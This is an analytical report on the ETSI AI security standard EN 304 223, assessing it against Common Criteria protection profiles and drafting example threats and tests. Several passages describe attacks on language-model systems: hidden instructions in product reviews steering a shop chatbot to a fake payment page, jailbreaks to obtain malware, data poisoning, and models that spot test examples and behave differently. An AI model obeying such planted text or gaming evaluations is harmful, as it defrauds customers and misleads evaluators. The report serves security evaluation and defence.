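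One organisation can belong to several groups, and it must then meet the requirements for each. For example, a hospital that buys a diagnostic model, adapts it using its own scans and runs it on its own servers would be a developer and a system operator, and probably a data custodian as well.

The division of duties is unclear in places. ETSI lists data custodians among the groups the supply chain principle mainly applies to, but none of the principle's six provisions gives them a duty. Principle 10 has no list of groups, so readers have to work out from each provision who is responsible. End-users have a duty under only one provision, which requires them and the other groups to protect sensitive data such as training data. It's unclear what this would mean for someone using a chatbot at home. The definition of affected entities also seems garbled, because taken literally it covers everyone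 and everything that an AI system does *not* directly affect.

A more serious problem is that responsibility for one AI system can be spread across several organisations. A Common Criteria certificate applies to one defined product, but the ETSI standard places almost all of its duties on organisations and doesn't specify who may claim conformance for the whole system. It recommends but doesn't require that operators ensure external providers follow the standard. An operator could therefore claim to meet every requirement for operators while running a model whose developer met none of the requirements for developers. Even if the claim were honest, a customer could easily take it to cover the model.

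### From the UK code to TS 104 223

The UK government chose ETSI because industry has a key role there, its standards are free, and it usually works fast. The committee finished the technical specification on 15 April 2025, two and a half months after the code came out. This was quick partly because a technical specification needs only the approval of the committee that produces it. ETSI announced the specification on 23 April, describing its provisions as 72 "trackable principles".

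ETSI (2025) kept the substance of the provisions and mostly changed the wording. It removed "your" from the principle titles and replaced "UK consumers" with "consumers". It changed "may" to "can" in a sentence about developers giving others access to the log of changes to a system's prompts, because its drafting rules reserve "may" for permission and the sentence describes a possibility. It also corrected a sentence on disposal that seemed to be about protecting security issues instead of protecting systems from them.

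Some changes were substantive. ETSI extended the definition of system operators to include organisations that maintain a system, and explained how the roles relate to those in the EU AI Act. Developers can be "providers" under the Act, and operators can be "deployers", or providers if they change the system. ETSI left out a table of common cases that helped organisations work out whether they were developers or operators. The table had also indicated that a company that only sells other people's models, without developing or deploying them, would probably fall outside the code, which resellers now have to infer from ETSI's definitions.

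ETSI also appears to have introduced a mistake by swapping two references. The principle on assets refers readers to clause 5.2.3 for details on securing data and to clause 5.2.2 for provisions on open source, but clause 5.2.3 covers the supply chain, including poorly documented models, and clause 5.2.2 covers infrastructure and has a rule on where training data may be kept. The European Standard leaves these references unchanged. It also keeps the unclear definition of affected entities and a stray mention of "the voluntary Code" in the definition of end-users.

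These slips are minor, but they suggest that few people tried to apply the text line by line before ETSI approved it. Evaluators of a protection profile would probably find such errors, because they have to use every definition and cross-reference.

### Reference lists and claims of conformance

The European Standard repeats the technical specification's 72 provisions word for word. The main change concerns the documents that ETSI cites. Standards can cite normative references, which readers need in order to apply the standard, and informative references, which only help them.

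In TS 104 223, ETSI listed 21 normative references and described them as "necessary for the application of the present document". This list would have made it very awkward to claim conformance. It included ISO/IEC 27001, a widely used standard for managing information security, but also OpenAI's beta *Preparedness Framework*, a guide to Google's security framework, and Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails, a software toolkit. It also included both the second draft and the final version of the same NIST framework.

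Several of the references had no date, and under ETSI's rules an undated reference means the latest version. One was the OWASP AI Exchange, a community resource that its contributors keep revising. Taken literally, this rule would have allowed the contributors to change what a supplier needed in order to apply the specification, without any action by ETSI.

ETSI probably didn't intend to make the referenced documents mandatory. The specification lists them at the start of each principle without requiring compliance, and ETSI describes them as signposts to related work. But a supplier claiming conformance would have had to explain why it was treating "necessary" documents as optional, and a cautious assessor might have disagreed.

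The European Standard removes the problem because it has no normative references. ETSI moved all 21 documents to an informative list, which it describes as "not required for conformance", so a supplier only has to meet the text of the standard.

Without normative references, the standard has nothing to make its vague provisions precise. For example, one provision requires developers and operators to follow "secure software supply chain processes" but doesn't identify any, and the documents listed beside the principle are now optional. One company might keep a signed inventory of every software component while another only checks that its suppliers exist, and both could claim to comply. By contrast, NIAP's profile names a specific package of requirements for TLS. ETSI's standard would be better with a few well-chosen normative references than with either 21 or none.

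ETSI's informative list also includes its implementation guide, TR 104 128, and its specification for assessing conformance, TS 104 216. Suppliers can therefore claim to meet EN 304 223 without using either.

The standard has no clause on what a claim of conformance must contain. The closest thing to a rule is a footnote in the government's response to the consultation, which states that anyone seeking to follow the code should at least meet all the "shall" requirements. The footnote doesn't explain what to do when a requirement doesn't suit a particular system. ETSI notes that some provisions for developers are "less applicable" to open-source models and refers readers to the implementation guide. A protection profile would handle such cases with a conditional requirement.

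### What national standards bodies have to do

A European Standard needs wider approval than a technical specification. In September 2025 ETSI submitted a complete draft to a combined public enquiry and vote, which closed on 8 December. National standards organisations approved the text, according to the ETSI press release, and the provisions remained unchanged from April.

ETSI set 31 March 2026 as the latest date for announcing the approved standard nationally. By 30 September 2026, each national standards body had to publish it as a national standard or endorse it, and withdraw any national standard with conflicting requirements.

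Some national standards bodies acted long before the deadline. Estonia's version took effect on 31 December 2025. Slovenia published ETSI's text as an identical national standard in January 2026, and Serbia, which is outside the EU, published its version on 31 March. The UK code is government guidance, not a national standard, so the duty to withdraw conflicting standards doesn't apply to it.

The UK code and the European standard are both voluntary. EU law defines a standard as a specification with which compliance is not compulsory. In the European standard, "shall" marks what a company must do to claim that it meets the standard. The UK government likewise defines "shall" in its code as indicating "a requirement for the voluntary Code".

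Like the earlier guidance, the standard can become binding through a contract, and a government could require it in public tenders or legislation. A shared European text makes this easier because buyers in different countries can cite the same document. The buyer would still have to decide what evidence to accept.

### The standard's position under the EU AI Act

The European Commission can ask standards bodies to write standards in support of an EU law. If the Commission accepts a standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*, companies that follow the standard are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. This gives companies a strong reason to follow the standard, even though it is voluntary.

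The Commission sent its request for AI Act standards to CEN and CENELEC, the other two European standards organisations. Scott Cadzow, who chairs the ETSI committee that produced both documents, told a workshop in May 2025 that ETSI "has not been invited" to respond (Cadzow, 2025, *AI Security Standards*).

ETSI (2026) didn't mention the AI Act when it announced the European Standard, EN 304 223. The standard's entry in the Estonian catalogue lists "None" under directives or regulations. A company therefore shouldn't expect the standard to give it a presumption of conformity with the Act.

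The standard may still be useful to companies preparing for the Act. Cadzow said that ETSI had compared its own work, including TS 104 223, with the Act and found that, taken together, it matched most of the Act's requirements. A company relying on EN 304 223 alone would have to show a regulator, requirement by requirement, how following it satisfied the law.

### Whether the UK code has caught up

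When the UK government published its *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), it promised to update the code to mirror the future ETSI standard. In January 2026 the technology trade association techUK reported in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* that the update would happen "soon". On 19 May 2026, the code's web page still showed no change since 31 January 2025.

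The delay matters less because the provisions barely differ. The government predicted that early adopters of its code would be at least partly compliant with the eventual standard. In fact, an organisation that met every requirement in the UK code should have little left to do for EN 304 223 apart from checking the revised roles. For instance, a company that maintains an AI system for a client without having deployed it is a system operator under the European Standard, but might not be one under the UK code.

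## Which systems and which threats the requirements cover

A protection profile names a type of product, then sets out the security problem that products of that type have to solve. EN 304 223 applies to AI in general rather than to one type of product, and it leaves each organisation to work out its own threats. ETSI's optional implementation guide partly fills both gaps.

### A scope as wide as AI

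The standard covers "AI models and systems", including deep neural networks. ETSI defines an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set. Taken literally, that includes a spreadsheet that forecasts sales. The vendor of an older fraud filter built from hand-written rules could reasonably argue either that the standard covers it or that it doesn't. The NCSC and CISA guidelines of 2023 are clearer because they exclude rule-based AI.

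The standard explicitly excludes only academics who build and test AI systems purely for research and won't deploy them. A model that is exempt in a university laboratory could therefore fall under the standard once a company puts it into service.

A document can be very broad and still work as a protection profile. NIAP's profile for application software is one example, and it defines where the product ends. The ETSI standard sets no such boundary, and the duties it gives organisations extend well beyond any product to staff training, cloud contracts and a policy on vulnerability reports. The closest it comes to a boundary is the inventory of assets that organisations must keep, including how the assets connect. An evaluator could use this inventory to start defining a target of evaluation, but each organisation compiles its own, and the standard doesn't specify which of the assets a claim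 of conformance covers.

Some of ETSI's other work is narrower. Its requirements for AI computing platforms cover a much more specific type of product, and it has planned a report, TR 104 159, on the risks of generative AI, according to Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems*.

### One provision in four scenarios

ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) divides this broad scope into four scenarios, two of which involve developing a large language model (LLM):

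- Chatbot app: an organisation builds a chatbot on a language model that another company runs. The examples are a large enterprise, a small online shop, a hospital and a local council.
- Fraud detection: a mid-sized software company takes an openly available model, trains it further and hosts it as a service that looks for fraudulent transactions.
- LLM provider: a technology company develops a model that handles text, audio and images, and sells access to it through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send it requests.
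- Open-access LLM: a small organisation develops a model for a specialised use, such as contract negotiation, and releases it for others to download.

For each provision, the guide suggests measures for these scenarios. The table summarises some of them for four provisions.

| Provision | Chatbot app | Fraud detection | LLM provider | Open-access LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-2: systems shall withstand adversarial attacks | Check inputs for prompt injection | Counter poisoning, evasion and model extraction | Prevent jailbreaking, data extraction and unsafe use | Similar to the LLM provider, plus safeguards for people who reuse the model |
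| 5.2.2-2: developers shall control attacks through an API | Limit requests, so that nobody attacks the underlying model through the app | Limit requests | Limit each user to "X requests per minute" | Not applicable |
| 5.2.4-1.2: developers shall release hashes of model components | Not applicable | Give hashes to clients who receive the model | Keep hashes internally and share them if, say, a cloud company hosts the model | Publish hashes on model hubs, the website and the code repository |
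| 5.4.2-4: operators and developers should monitor behaviour over time | No action | Watch for changes in transactions and fraudsters' tactics | Watch for new slang and emojis that could get past filters | No action |

The single-sentence first provision poses a different security problem in each scenario. Someone attacking the fraud detector wants a payment made with a stolen card to look normal, while someone attacking the LLM provider's model might want it to produce text that it should refuse to write. A laboratory would learn very little about one of these systems by thoroughly testing the other.

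The two "not applicable" entries make sense. The chatbot's developer doesn't give anyone a model, so it has nothing to hash. Limits on requests are no use for an open-access model, because an attacker can download it and query it without restriction. Both exemptions also follow from the standard's wording, since the provision on hashes covers only components that developers make available to others, and the one on APIs begins "If a Developer offers an API". Of the standard's 72 provisions, 12 open with "if" or "where", much like the conditional requirements in a protection profile, so the standard adapts to different products better than its scope suggests.

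Not monitoring the chatbot is harder to defend. ETSI reasons that the chatbot's behaviour shouldn't drift because users' prompts don't train the model. But the company that runs the model can replace it with a new version, which could suddenly change how the chatbot behaves. Elsewhere in the guide, ETSI itself suggests tracking how often conversations need a human, because this can reveal that the chatbot is gradually getting worse.

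ETSI also adjusts its advice to the size of the organisation. For example, the small team behind the open-access model can skip a formal risk management framework and describe its risk assessments on a wiki page. This is sensible in a guide, since a small team can't run a compliance department. But a protection profile sets the same requirements for every product of its type, and a small vendor's model can be as attractive to attackers as a large vendor's.

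### The threats ETSI names

The standard itself names very few threats. ETSI mentions data poisoning, "model obfuscation" and indirect prompt injection in the introduction. One provision adds model inversion and membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in the training data). Of these, ETSI defines only data poisoning and model inversion. "Model obfuscation" could mean either that an attacker hides something in a model or just that models are hard to understand.

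The standard requires developers and operators to analyse the threats to their own systems, and does not supply a list of threats. This is reasonable for such a broad document, because no short list would suit both a chatbot and a fraud detector. But two suppliers can meet the requirement with very different lists, so buyers are in much the same position as when a security target is not based on a protection profile.

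The guide has a longer list of common threats, including backdoors, model theft and denial of service. ETSI refers readers to the security organisations OWASP, MITRE and NIST for complete catalogues. Most items on the list are names of attack techniques, with no indication of who would carry them out. "Excessive agency", which ETSI defines as a system's ability to act beyond its intended scope, is a weakness that an attacker could exploit rather than an attack.

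ETSI already had material for a more precise statement. ETSI's *AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025) describes how threats, threat agents and assets relate, and covers AI as both an attacker and a target. It focuses on software that performs specific, predefined tasks, so it suits the fraud detector better than a general-purpose language model. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2025) describes the challenges to confidentiality, integrity and availability at each stage of the machine learning life cycle. The guide refers readers to both documents, but the standard does not cite either.

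### Tracing provisions to threats

The guide has a "Related threats/risks" entry under every provision, similar to the rationale in a protection profile. For example, one provision limits an AI system's permissions on other systems to those it needs. ETSI explains that the AI system's actions are not fully predictable and that an attacker can coerce it, which could lead to unauthorised access or stolen data.

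Most entries are weaker because they treat the absence of the control as the threat. Thirty of the 72 begin with "Without", and many others begin with "Lack of" or "Failure to". In the entry for the vulnerability disclosure policy, for instance, the threat is that vulnerabilities can go unreported without one. The same reasoning could justify any provision, however pointless. A rationale can expose an unjustified requirement only if it states the threat independently of that requirement. NIAP's rationale at least starts from threats that the profile has already described.

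A rationale should also show that every threat has a requirement to address it. The guide has no table listing the requirements for each threat, so they have to be traced by hand. Prompt injection is named in only one of the 72 entries, which is for a provision on staff training. Evasion, in which an attacker alters an input so that the model misjudges it, isn't named in any entry, although it is probably the main threat to a fraud detector.

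The requirements cover both attacks, because provision 5.1.2-2 requires systems to withstand adversarial attacks and the guide's suggested measures for it mention both. But the "Related threats/risks" entry for that provision mainly states that organisations don't always prevent breaches. The gap is therefore in how the guide documents its reasoning, and a simple table matching threats to provisions would have revealed it.

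### Missing assumptions

Neither the standard nor the guide lists assumptions about the environment, but the standard needs fewer than a profile does because it places duties on the organisations that run the environment. For example, NIAP assumes that administrators are not careless, while ETSI requires organisations to train their staff.

This works less well for risks that another company controls. The chatbot's operator depends on the company that runs the model, and the standard only recommends that operators get assurance that outside parties can handle the risks those parties are responsible for.

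Some of the guide's examples also depend on assumptions that ETSI doesn't state. ETSI rates indirect prompt injection as a high risk for a chatbot used in recruitment, but a low risk for one that summarises internal documents. The low rating makes sense if only trusted staff write the documents. If the company's files also include emails from customers, an outsider could plant instructions in them, and the rating would be wrong. A protection profile would have to state the assumption, so a buyer could check whether it held for their own organisation.

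### How strong an attacker

Provision 5.1.2-2 doesn't limit which attackers a system has to withstand. ETSI can't mean every possible attacker, because it acknowledges elsewhere in the standard that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls. A supplier could read the provision as requiring resistance to an amateur, while the buyer expects resistance to an intelligence agency.

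Common Criteria rates an attacker's potential. Ruiz Gualda's *The public domain* (2009) lists five factors: elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the product, window of opportunity and equipment. Specialists adapt these factors to particular types of product. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, does this for smartcards in *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025). The research project EURO-MILS did the same in its *Addendum to CEM* for systems that keep programs of different sensitivity apart on one machine.

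AI systems would need their own way of rating attack potential, which ISO's project on attack potential for deep learning may eventually provide. For a model behind an API, the number of queries an attacker can make probably matters more than equipment. For a model that anyone can download, queries are unlimited, so computing power matters more.

ETSI cautions in an annex to the guide that people often misjudge an attacker's motivation before an attack. That is a good reason to avoid basing requirements on motives, but a profile needs an assumption only about the attacker's resources.

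### Misuse of AI

The scope of ETSI's guide excludes the misuse of AI, such as using a model to produce misinformation or conduct cyber attacks. ETSI still expects the guide to reduce misuse, and lists seven measures that could help, including human oversight, rate limits and the monitoring of prohibited uses. The Problem Statement also treats misuse separately from attacks on AI.

Despite this exclusion, some of the guide's examples cover misuse. ETSI advises chatbot operators to prepare for a case in which the authorities tell them that others have used their service for misinformation for the past six months. It also suggests that the developer of an open-access model watermark the model's output to help identify phishing attacks written with it.

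There is a good case for excluding misuse. In a typical case, the system works as designed for someone who is allowed to use it, and the harm falls on a third party. A laboratory would have to decide which uses were harmful, which is largely a question of law and policy on which countries disagree. NIAP's profile also excludes hostile users, so there is a precedent in security evaluation. A developer that has released its model for download can forbid misuse in the licence but has little power to stop it.

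However, the assumption that users mean well suits office software on an employee's laptop much better than a public chatbot, which anyone can use. Misuse is also hard to separate from attack when a user jailbreaks a model, which means wording a request to get around the model's restrictions. ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs, causing errors or unintended outcomes. A jailbreak fits this definition whatever the user wants the output for, so a jailbreak intended to produce misinformation is both an attack that the system has to withstand and a form of misuse that the guide excludes.

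The exclusion seems right for a security baseline, but ETSI should have defined it more carefully. One workable rule would be whether the user got around a restriction the supplier had declared. If a supplier claims its model refuses to write malware and a crafted prompt produces some, a security control has failed and an evaluator can demonstrate it. No control has failed when someone asks the model for an ordinary business letter and then uses it in a fraud, so other rules should address that harm.

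### An illustrative security problem definition

A security problem definition for one of ETSI's scenarios could be quite short. The following draft is an illustration, not ETSI's text. It covers the small online shop's chatbot, which answers questions about products, retrieves text from the shop's website and looks up orders.

The product consists of the application's code, its system prompt (the standing instructions it gives the model), its store of retrieved text, and the software that connects it to the order system. The language model, the order system, the cloud host and the customer's device are part of the environment.

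**Threats.** The last column gives the closest provisions in EN 304 223.

| Threat | Agent | Adverse action | Asset | Provisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T.CHAT | Anyone using the chat window | Writes messages that make the chatbot reveal another customer's orders | Customers' personal data | 5.1.2-2, 5.1.2-6 |
| T.PLANTED_TEXT | The author of a product review | Hides instructions in the review, so that the chatbot sends customers to a fake payment page | Customers' payment details | 5.1.2-2, 5.2.1-4.1 |
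| T.FLOOD | Someone running an automated program | Sends so many messages that customers can't use the chatbot | Availability of the service | 5.1.2-2 |
| T.STOLEN_LOGIN | An outsider with a staff password | Changes the system prompt | Integrity of the chatbot's instructions | 5.2.1-2, 5.2.2-1 |
| T.EAVESDROP | An attacker on the network | Reads messages between the customer and the chatbot | Confidentiality of conversations | 5.2.1-4 |

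**Assumptions.**

- A.MODEL: the company that runs the model keeps messages confidential, doesn't train on them and gives notice before changing the model.
- A.PLATFORM: the cloud host and the order system enforce the permissions that the shop sets.
- A.ADMIN: the shop's administrators are neither careless nor hostile.

**Organisational policy.** P.NOTICE: the shop tells customers how it uses and stores their conversations (provision 5.3.1-1).

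The attacker has one week, an ordinary computer, published attack techniques and no inside knowledge of the chatbot. For T.CHAT and T.PLANTED_TEXT, the attacker can send up to 1,000 messages. These figures are placeholders that a technical community would have to replace.

The draft deliberately doesn't assume that customers are honest. The chatbot's security depends heavily on A.MODEL, because the model's operator could break most of that security by changing the model without warning. The shop could support part of this assumption through its contract. In one example from ETSI's guide, a chatbot developer switches model providers because the old one refuses to include terms on encryption, data retention and retraining.

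Filling in the last column also reveals two weaknesses in the standard's wording. The provision on limiting requests applies only to developers that offer an API, and this shop offers only a chat window. ETSI notes in its guide that rate limits can be relevant to user interfaces too, but suppliers don't have to follow the guide. The provision on checking inputs, 5.2.1-4.1, applies "when designing the model", which the shop never does. For both threats, only the general duty to withstand attacks applies to the shop.

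Even this draft wouldn't suit every chatbot in ETSI's scenario. The hospital's chatbot gives health advice, so a false answer could injure someone. The council's chatbot handles planning applications, and an applicant might try to influence the outcome with hidden instructions. The two could probably share the threats from networks and stolen passwords, but each would also need its own threats and assets.

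## Which requirements an evaluator could test

A security problem definition like the one for the shop's chatbot identifies the attacks that matter. An evaluator also needs requirements that the product can pass or fail. Most of the 72 provisions in EN 304 223 are instead instructions to organisations about what to do or write down. Only nine describe a technical feature that an evaluator could look for in an AI system or its environment.

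### Four kinds of provision

The provisions fall into four kinds, depending on what an evaluator would have to examine: functions of the product, results to achieve, documents to produce and duties on the organisation.

To repeat the count, find the first "shall" in a provision, or the first "should" if it has no "shall", and look at what the main verb demands. If the verb is "ensure", look at what has to be ensured. If it demands two things, go by the first. Ignore any examples. Then ask these questions in order and stop at the first yes:

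1. Does the provision name a particular technical feature of the AI system, its files or the environment where people build or run it? If so, it is a function. Event logs count as functions because software normally writes them.
2. Does it set a condition that the system or its data must meet, but leave the means open? If so, it is a result.
3. Does it call for information that someone has to record or pass on, such as a plan, a contract or a notice to users? If so, it is a document.
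4. Anything else is a duty. This includes training, testing, supplying patches, and managing risks by unnamed means.

| Kind | Provisions in EN 304 223 | Total | Containing "shall" | "Should" only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | 5.1.2-6, 5.1.4-1, 5.1.4-3, 5.2.1-3.1, 5.2.1-4.1, 5.2.2-3, 5.2.4-1.2, 5.2.4-3, 5.4.2-1 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Results | 5.1.2-2, 5.1.4-2, 5.2.1-4, 5.2.1-4.2, 5.2.2-2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
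| Documents | 5.1.1-2.1, 5.1.2-3, 5.1.3-2, 5.1.4-5, 5.2.1-1, 5.2.1-3, 5.2.2-4, 5.2.2-5, 5.2.2-6, 5.2.3-2, 5.2.3-2.2, 5.2.3-4, 5.2.4-1, 5.2.4-1.1, 5.2.4-2, 5.2.4-2.1, 5.2.5-3, 5.3.1-1, 5.3.1-2, 5.3.1-2.1, 5.3.1-2.2 | 21 | 15 | 6 |
| Duties | All others | 37 | 24 | 13 |
| **Total** | | **72** | **49** | **23** |

Duties and documents make up 58 of the 72 provisions, or about four fifths. Some of the sorting is debatable, because eight of the duties could well lead to a change in a system or its data, such as a patch or a deleted model (5.1.3-1.2, 5.1.3-1.3, 5.2.1-2, 5.2.3-2.1, 5.4.1-1, 5.4.1-1.1, 5.5.1-1 and 5.5.1-2). Even if all eight counted as functions, functions would make up less than a quarter of the total.

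A laboratory couldn't check all nine functions by examining only the product it receives. Provision 5.2.2-3, for example, requires developers to keep separate environments for development and for tuning models. An evaluator would need access to the developer's systems to confirm that.

### A duty: training staff

Provision 5.1.1-1 requires an organisation to include AI security content in its cyber security training and to review and update that content regularly. An auditor could ask for the course material, its revision history and perhaps an attendance list. None of this evidence involves the product, so all of a company's products would get the same verdict on this provision. A company with an excellent course could still ship a chatbot that leaks customers' orders.

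The examples in ETSI's implementation guide also show how much the evidence could vary. The chatbot's developers take a course that covers personal data, system configuration and OWASP's list of the ten main risks for language-model applications. The small team behind the open-access model does "self-training" from national guidelines and similar material. An auditor would have to decide whether this counts as a training programme.

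The requirement is still worthwhile because developers who understand prompt injection will probably build safer chatbots, but checking it requires an audit of the organisation.

### A document: records of public training data

Provision 5.2.4-2 requires developers who train a model on publicly available data to document how they obtained the data, where it came from and how the model uses it. ETSI explains in the provision that someone may have poisoned the data, and that developers are likely to find out only after training, if at all. If a website later turns out to have been poisoned, good records let a developer work out which models it affects.

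An evaluator can easily confirm that a record exists, but will find it harder to tell whether the record would serve its purpose. A developer could write that it collected text from the public web with its own crawler in 2025 and used it for initial training. That record arguably answers all three questions, but it would be useless for tracing a particular page. The details that make tracing possible, such as the web address and the time of collection, appear only in the next provision, 5.2.4-2.1, which is a recommendation.

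A profile could make those details compulsory and add a practical test. The evaluator would pick 100 items at random from the training data and ask the developer for the source and date of each. Then the evaluator would name a website and ask which of the developer's models were trained on data from it. The evaluator would need access to the training data, since nobody can extract a complete list of sources from a finished model. Many developers would probably resist, because they treat their training data as a trade secret.

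### A function: hashes in profile form

Provision 5.2.4-1.2, which requires developers to release cryptographic hashes for model components they make available to others, is among the easiest to translate. The following draft is an illustration and not ETSI's text. It covers a model that customers download, and it fills the gaps that the provision shares with the similar recommendation in the 2023 guidelines.

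| Part | Draft |
|---|---|
| Threat | T.TAMPERED_MODEL: someone who controls a download site, or the connection to it, alters a model file, so that customers run a model the developer never released. |
| Objective | O.VERIFIABLE_MODEL: customers can detect any change to a model file since its release. |
| Functional requirement | FPT_MDL_EXT.1: the release shall include a manifest that lists every file needed to load the model, with its [selection: SHA-256, SHA-384, SHA-512] hash. The manifest shall carry the developer's digital signature, made with [assignment: signature algorithm]. |

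FPT is the Common Criteria class for protecting the product itself, and the component is invented. The evaluation activities could be:

1. Read the security target and the instructions for customers, and confirm that they identify the developer's signing key and explain how to check the manifest.
2. Download the release as a customer would, follow the instructions, and confirm that the signature and all the hashes are valid.
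3. Load the model while recording which files it opens, and confirm that the manifest lists them all.
4. Change one byte in a copy of each file, and confirm that the check reports every change.
5. Change a file and put its new hash in the manifest, and confirm that the signature check fails.

The last two steps adapt a test from NIAP's profile for application software. If an application verifies its own updates, the evaluator tampers with an update to invalidate its signature, tries to install it, and confirms that the installation fails. The evaluator then confirms that the genuine update installs.

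The signature requirement goes further than ETSI's provision, which requires only hashes. ETSI says the hashes let others verify the "authenticity" of the components, but hashes alone can't do this if an attacker can replace them along with the files. Stating the threat makes this gap obvious, while it is easy to miss in the original sentence.

This requirement should apply only when the developer hands over a model, as ETSI's provision does. The profile also needs an assumption that customers carry out the check, because a signed manifest protects only customers who verify it. NIAP similarly relies on the environment when it leaves the details of verifying installation packages to the platform.

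### A result: withstanding attacks

Provision 5.1.2-2 is much harder to translate. It requires developers and system operators to ensure that AI systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". A profile would have to split this into three separate requirements, because a chatbot could resist every attack but still crash when someone pastes in a very long message.

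Parts of the first requirement become ordinary functions once the threat is specific, as with T.CHAT, the threat to the privacy of the shop's customers. A profile could require software outside the model to return only the logged-in customer's orders. The evaluator would log in as one customer, request another customer's order through the chat window and directly from the order system, and confirm that both requests fail.

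This approach fails when the model itself has to make the right decision. Suppose a company that sells access to a language model declares that the model won't help to write malware. The same four-part form gives:

| Part | Draft |
|---|---|
| Threat | T.JAILBREAK: a user with access to the API crafts prompts that make the model write malware, defeating a restriction that the developer has declared. |
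| Objective | O.RESTRICTION: the model keeps to the declared restriction when users try to get around it. |
| Functional requirement | When an attacker with [assignment: attacker effort] uses [assignment: attack set], the model shall comply in no more than [assignment: pass threshold] of attempts. |
| Evaluation activity | Run the attacks within the permitted effort, count the successes and compare the result with the threshold. |

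EN 304 223 doesn't supply any of the three missing values. The technical community that writes the profile would have to set all three, or at least set limits on them. Profiles often leave blanks for the developer to fill in, but here a developer could choose weak attacks and a lenient threshold.

#### Attack set

Different attacks on the same model can produce different verdicts. ETSI (2024) compares many attacks in a report on security testing of machine-learning components. The fast gradient sign method uses the model's own gradients to find a small change to an input that increases the model's error. ETSI rates it as highly efficient but rates the quality of its examples as low, based partly on how close they stay to the original input. It rates the Carlini-Wagner attack as inefficient, but its examples as very high quality. A laboratory that tests a fraud detector with the first attack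 could therefore pass it, while a laboratory that uses the second fails it.

The community would also have to decide whether to publish the attacks. If it did, developers could train their models to recognise those attacks but leave them vulnerable to slight variations. ETSI warns testers to make sure a system isn't designed to spot test examples and behave differently. Keeping the attacks secret would avoid this problem, but other laboratories couldn't repeat the test and developers wouldn't know what their models have to withstand. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the types of attack and a program that generates new examples for each evaluation.

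Sharing attacks between laboratories has some scientific support. ETSI notes that adversarial examples made for one model often fool others, even those with a different architecture or training data, and considers this a reason to build a database of them. But most of the techniques it reviews come from image recognition, so a community writing a profile for language models would need to collect many of the attacks itself.

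#### Attacker effort

The laboratory needs to know how many attempts and how much computing power an attacker has, and what the attacker can see. ETSI separates attacks that need full knowledge of a model's internals from those that need none, and a profile could adopt this distinction. Anyone can inspect an open-access model, so the laboratory should use full-knowledge attacks on it. For a model behind an API, attacks that rely only on queries are more realistic, though an attacker can also train a substitute model on the answers and attack that with full knowledge.

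#### Pass threshold

ETSI has a precise way to express robustness for a classifier. Take an input *x* and a maximum distance *δ*. The classifier *f* is locally robust at *x* if

f(x′) = f(x) for every input x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ δ

A classifier is robust at an input if no change smaller than *δ* alters the classification. A profile could specify *δ* and how to measure the size of a change, and require the classifier to be robust at a given proportion of test inputs. For images, the size might be the largest change to any pixel.

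Distance is harder to define for a fraud detector. Adding €1 to a payment and changing its destination country might each alter one field, but a criminal may be able to make only one of these changes. Distance is even harder to define for language, because adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. A language-model profile would probably have to count successful attacks instead of measuring distance.

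ETSI also reviews coverage metrics, such as the share of a network's neurons that the tests activate. It considers these insufficient on their own because higher coverage doesn't necessarily make a model more robust. It recommends using a measure of robustness and a goal set before testing begins to decide when to stop testing, but EN 304 223 sets no such goal. Another ETSI report, TR 103 910, supplies metrics for correctness, robustness, bias and security, according to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *ETSI publishes technical report on testing AI and ML systems*. An evaluator using these metrics would still need to know what score is good enough.

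### Whether two laboratories would agree

Even with all three values fixed, chance can affect the verdict. A language model may refuse a prompt once and comply the next time, which is one reason for the Australian Cyber Security Centre's pessimism about testing agents. ETSI's 2024 report describes a related difficulty, the test oracle problem, in which testers of AI don't know all the correct results in advance. One remedy it describes is a probabilistic oracle, which uses statistical tests to estimate how likely a verdict is to be right.

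Two laboratories can run the same jailbreak test correctly and still reach different verdicts. Suppose each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, each laboratory makes 100 attempts, and a single success means that the model fails. Each laboratory then has a 0.99¹⁰⁰ chance, or about 37%, of seeing no successes and passing the model, so the two would disagree about 46% of the time.

Making more attempts and allowing some successes would help. If each laboratory made 1,000 attempts and allowed up to 20 successes, both would almost always pass this model. They would still often disagree about a model with a true success rate close to 2%, but any threshold has borderline cases.

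A threshold that makes laboratories agree may still be far too lenient for security. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker with 1,000 attempts would almost certainly get through. To keep that attacker's chance of even one success below 5%, the success rate per attempt would have to be under about 1 in 19,500. To show this with 95% confidence, a laboratory would need roughly 58,000 attempts without a success. It could make that many with automated prompts, but not with skilled human testers.

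These figures are probably optimistic because real attackers learn from each failure. A profile could instead treat a whole attack campaign as one test, in which a tester with defined skills gets 1,000 messages and the model fails if any of them works. This is closer to the real threat, but two testers with the same job title may differ greatly in ability.

Laboratories can make a test more repeatable by fixing the prompts, the model version and the settings that control randomness, but the result then applies only to that version and those prompts. ETSI (2026) said in January that audits at a single point in time "are no longer sufficient" for AI systems that change through updates, retraining and new data. ETSI was announcing a specification for automated, continuing assessment, so it had a reason to stress the weakness of one-off audits. But the point is sound, because AI suppliers change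 their models so often.

Testing a model is also different from testing the system around it. ETSI's 2024 report covers only the machine-learning component, although it notes that testers also need to check how that component integrates with others. A model might resist 99.9% of hidden instructions in a laboratory, but if the shop has connected it to a payment system with no further checks, the remaining 0.1% could still cost the shop a lot of money.

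### Testing without a pass mark

Under provision 5.2.5-1, developers must ensure that all models, applications and systems they release to operators or end-users "have been tested as part of a security assessment process". The provision doesn't require the models, applications or systems to pass, so a developer could find that half of the attacks on a model succeed, file the report, release the model and still meet the provision.

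The other testing provisions, including those on re-running evaluations of released models and retesting after major updates, don't set a pass mark either. Two recommendations come closer because they name outcomes the evaluation should rule out. Under 5.2.5-4, developers should check that outputs don't let people reverse engineer hidden parts of the model or its training data. Under 5.2.5-4.1, they should check that outputs don't give people unintended influence over the system.

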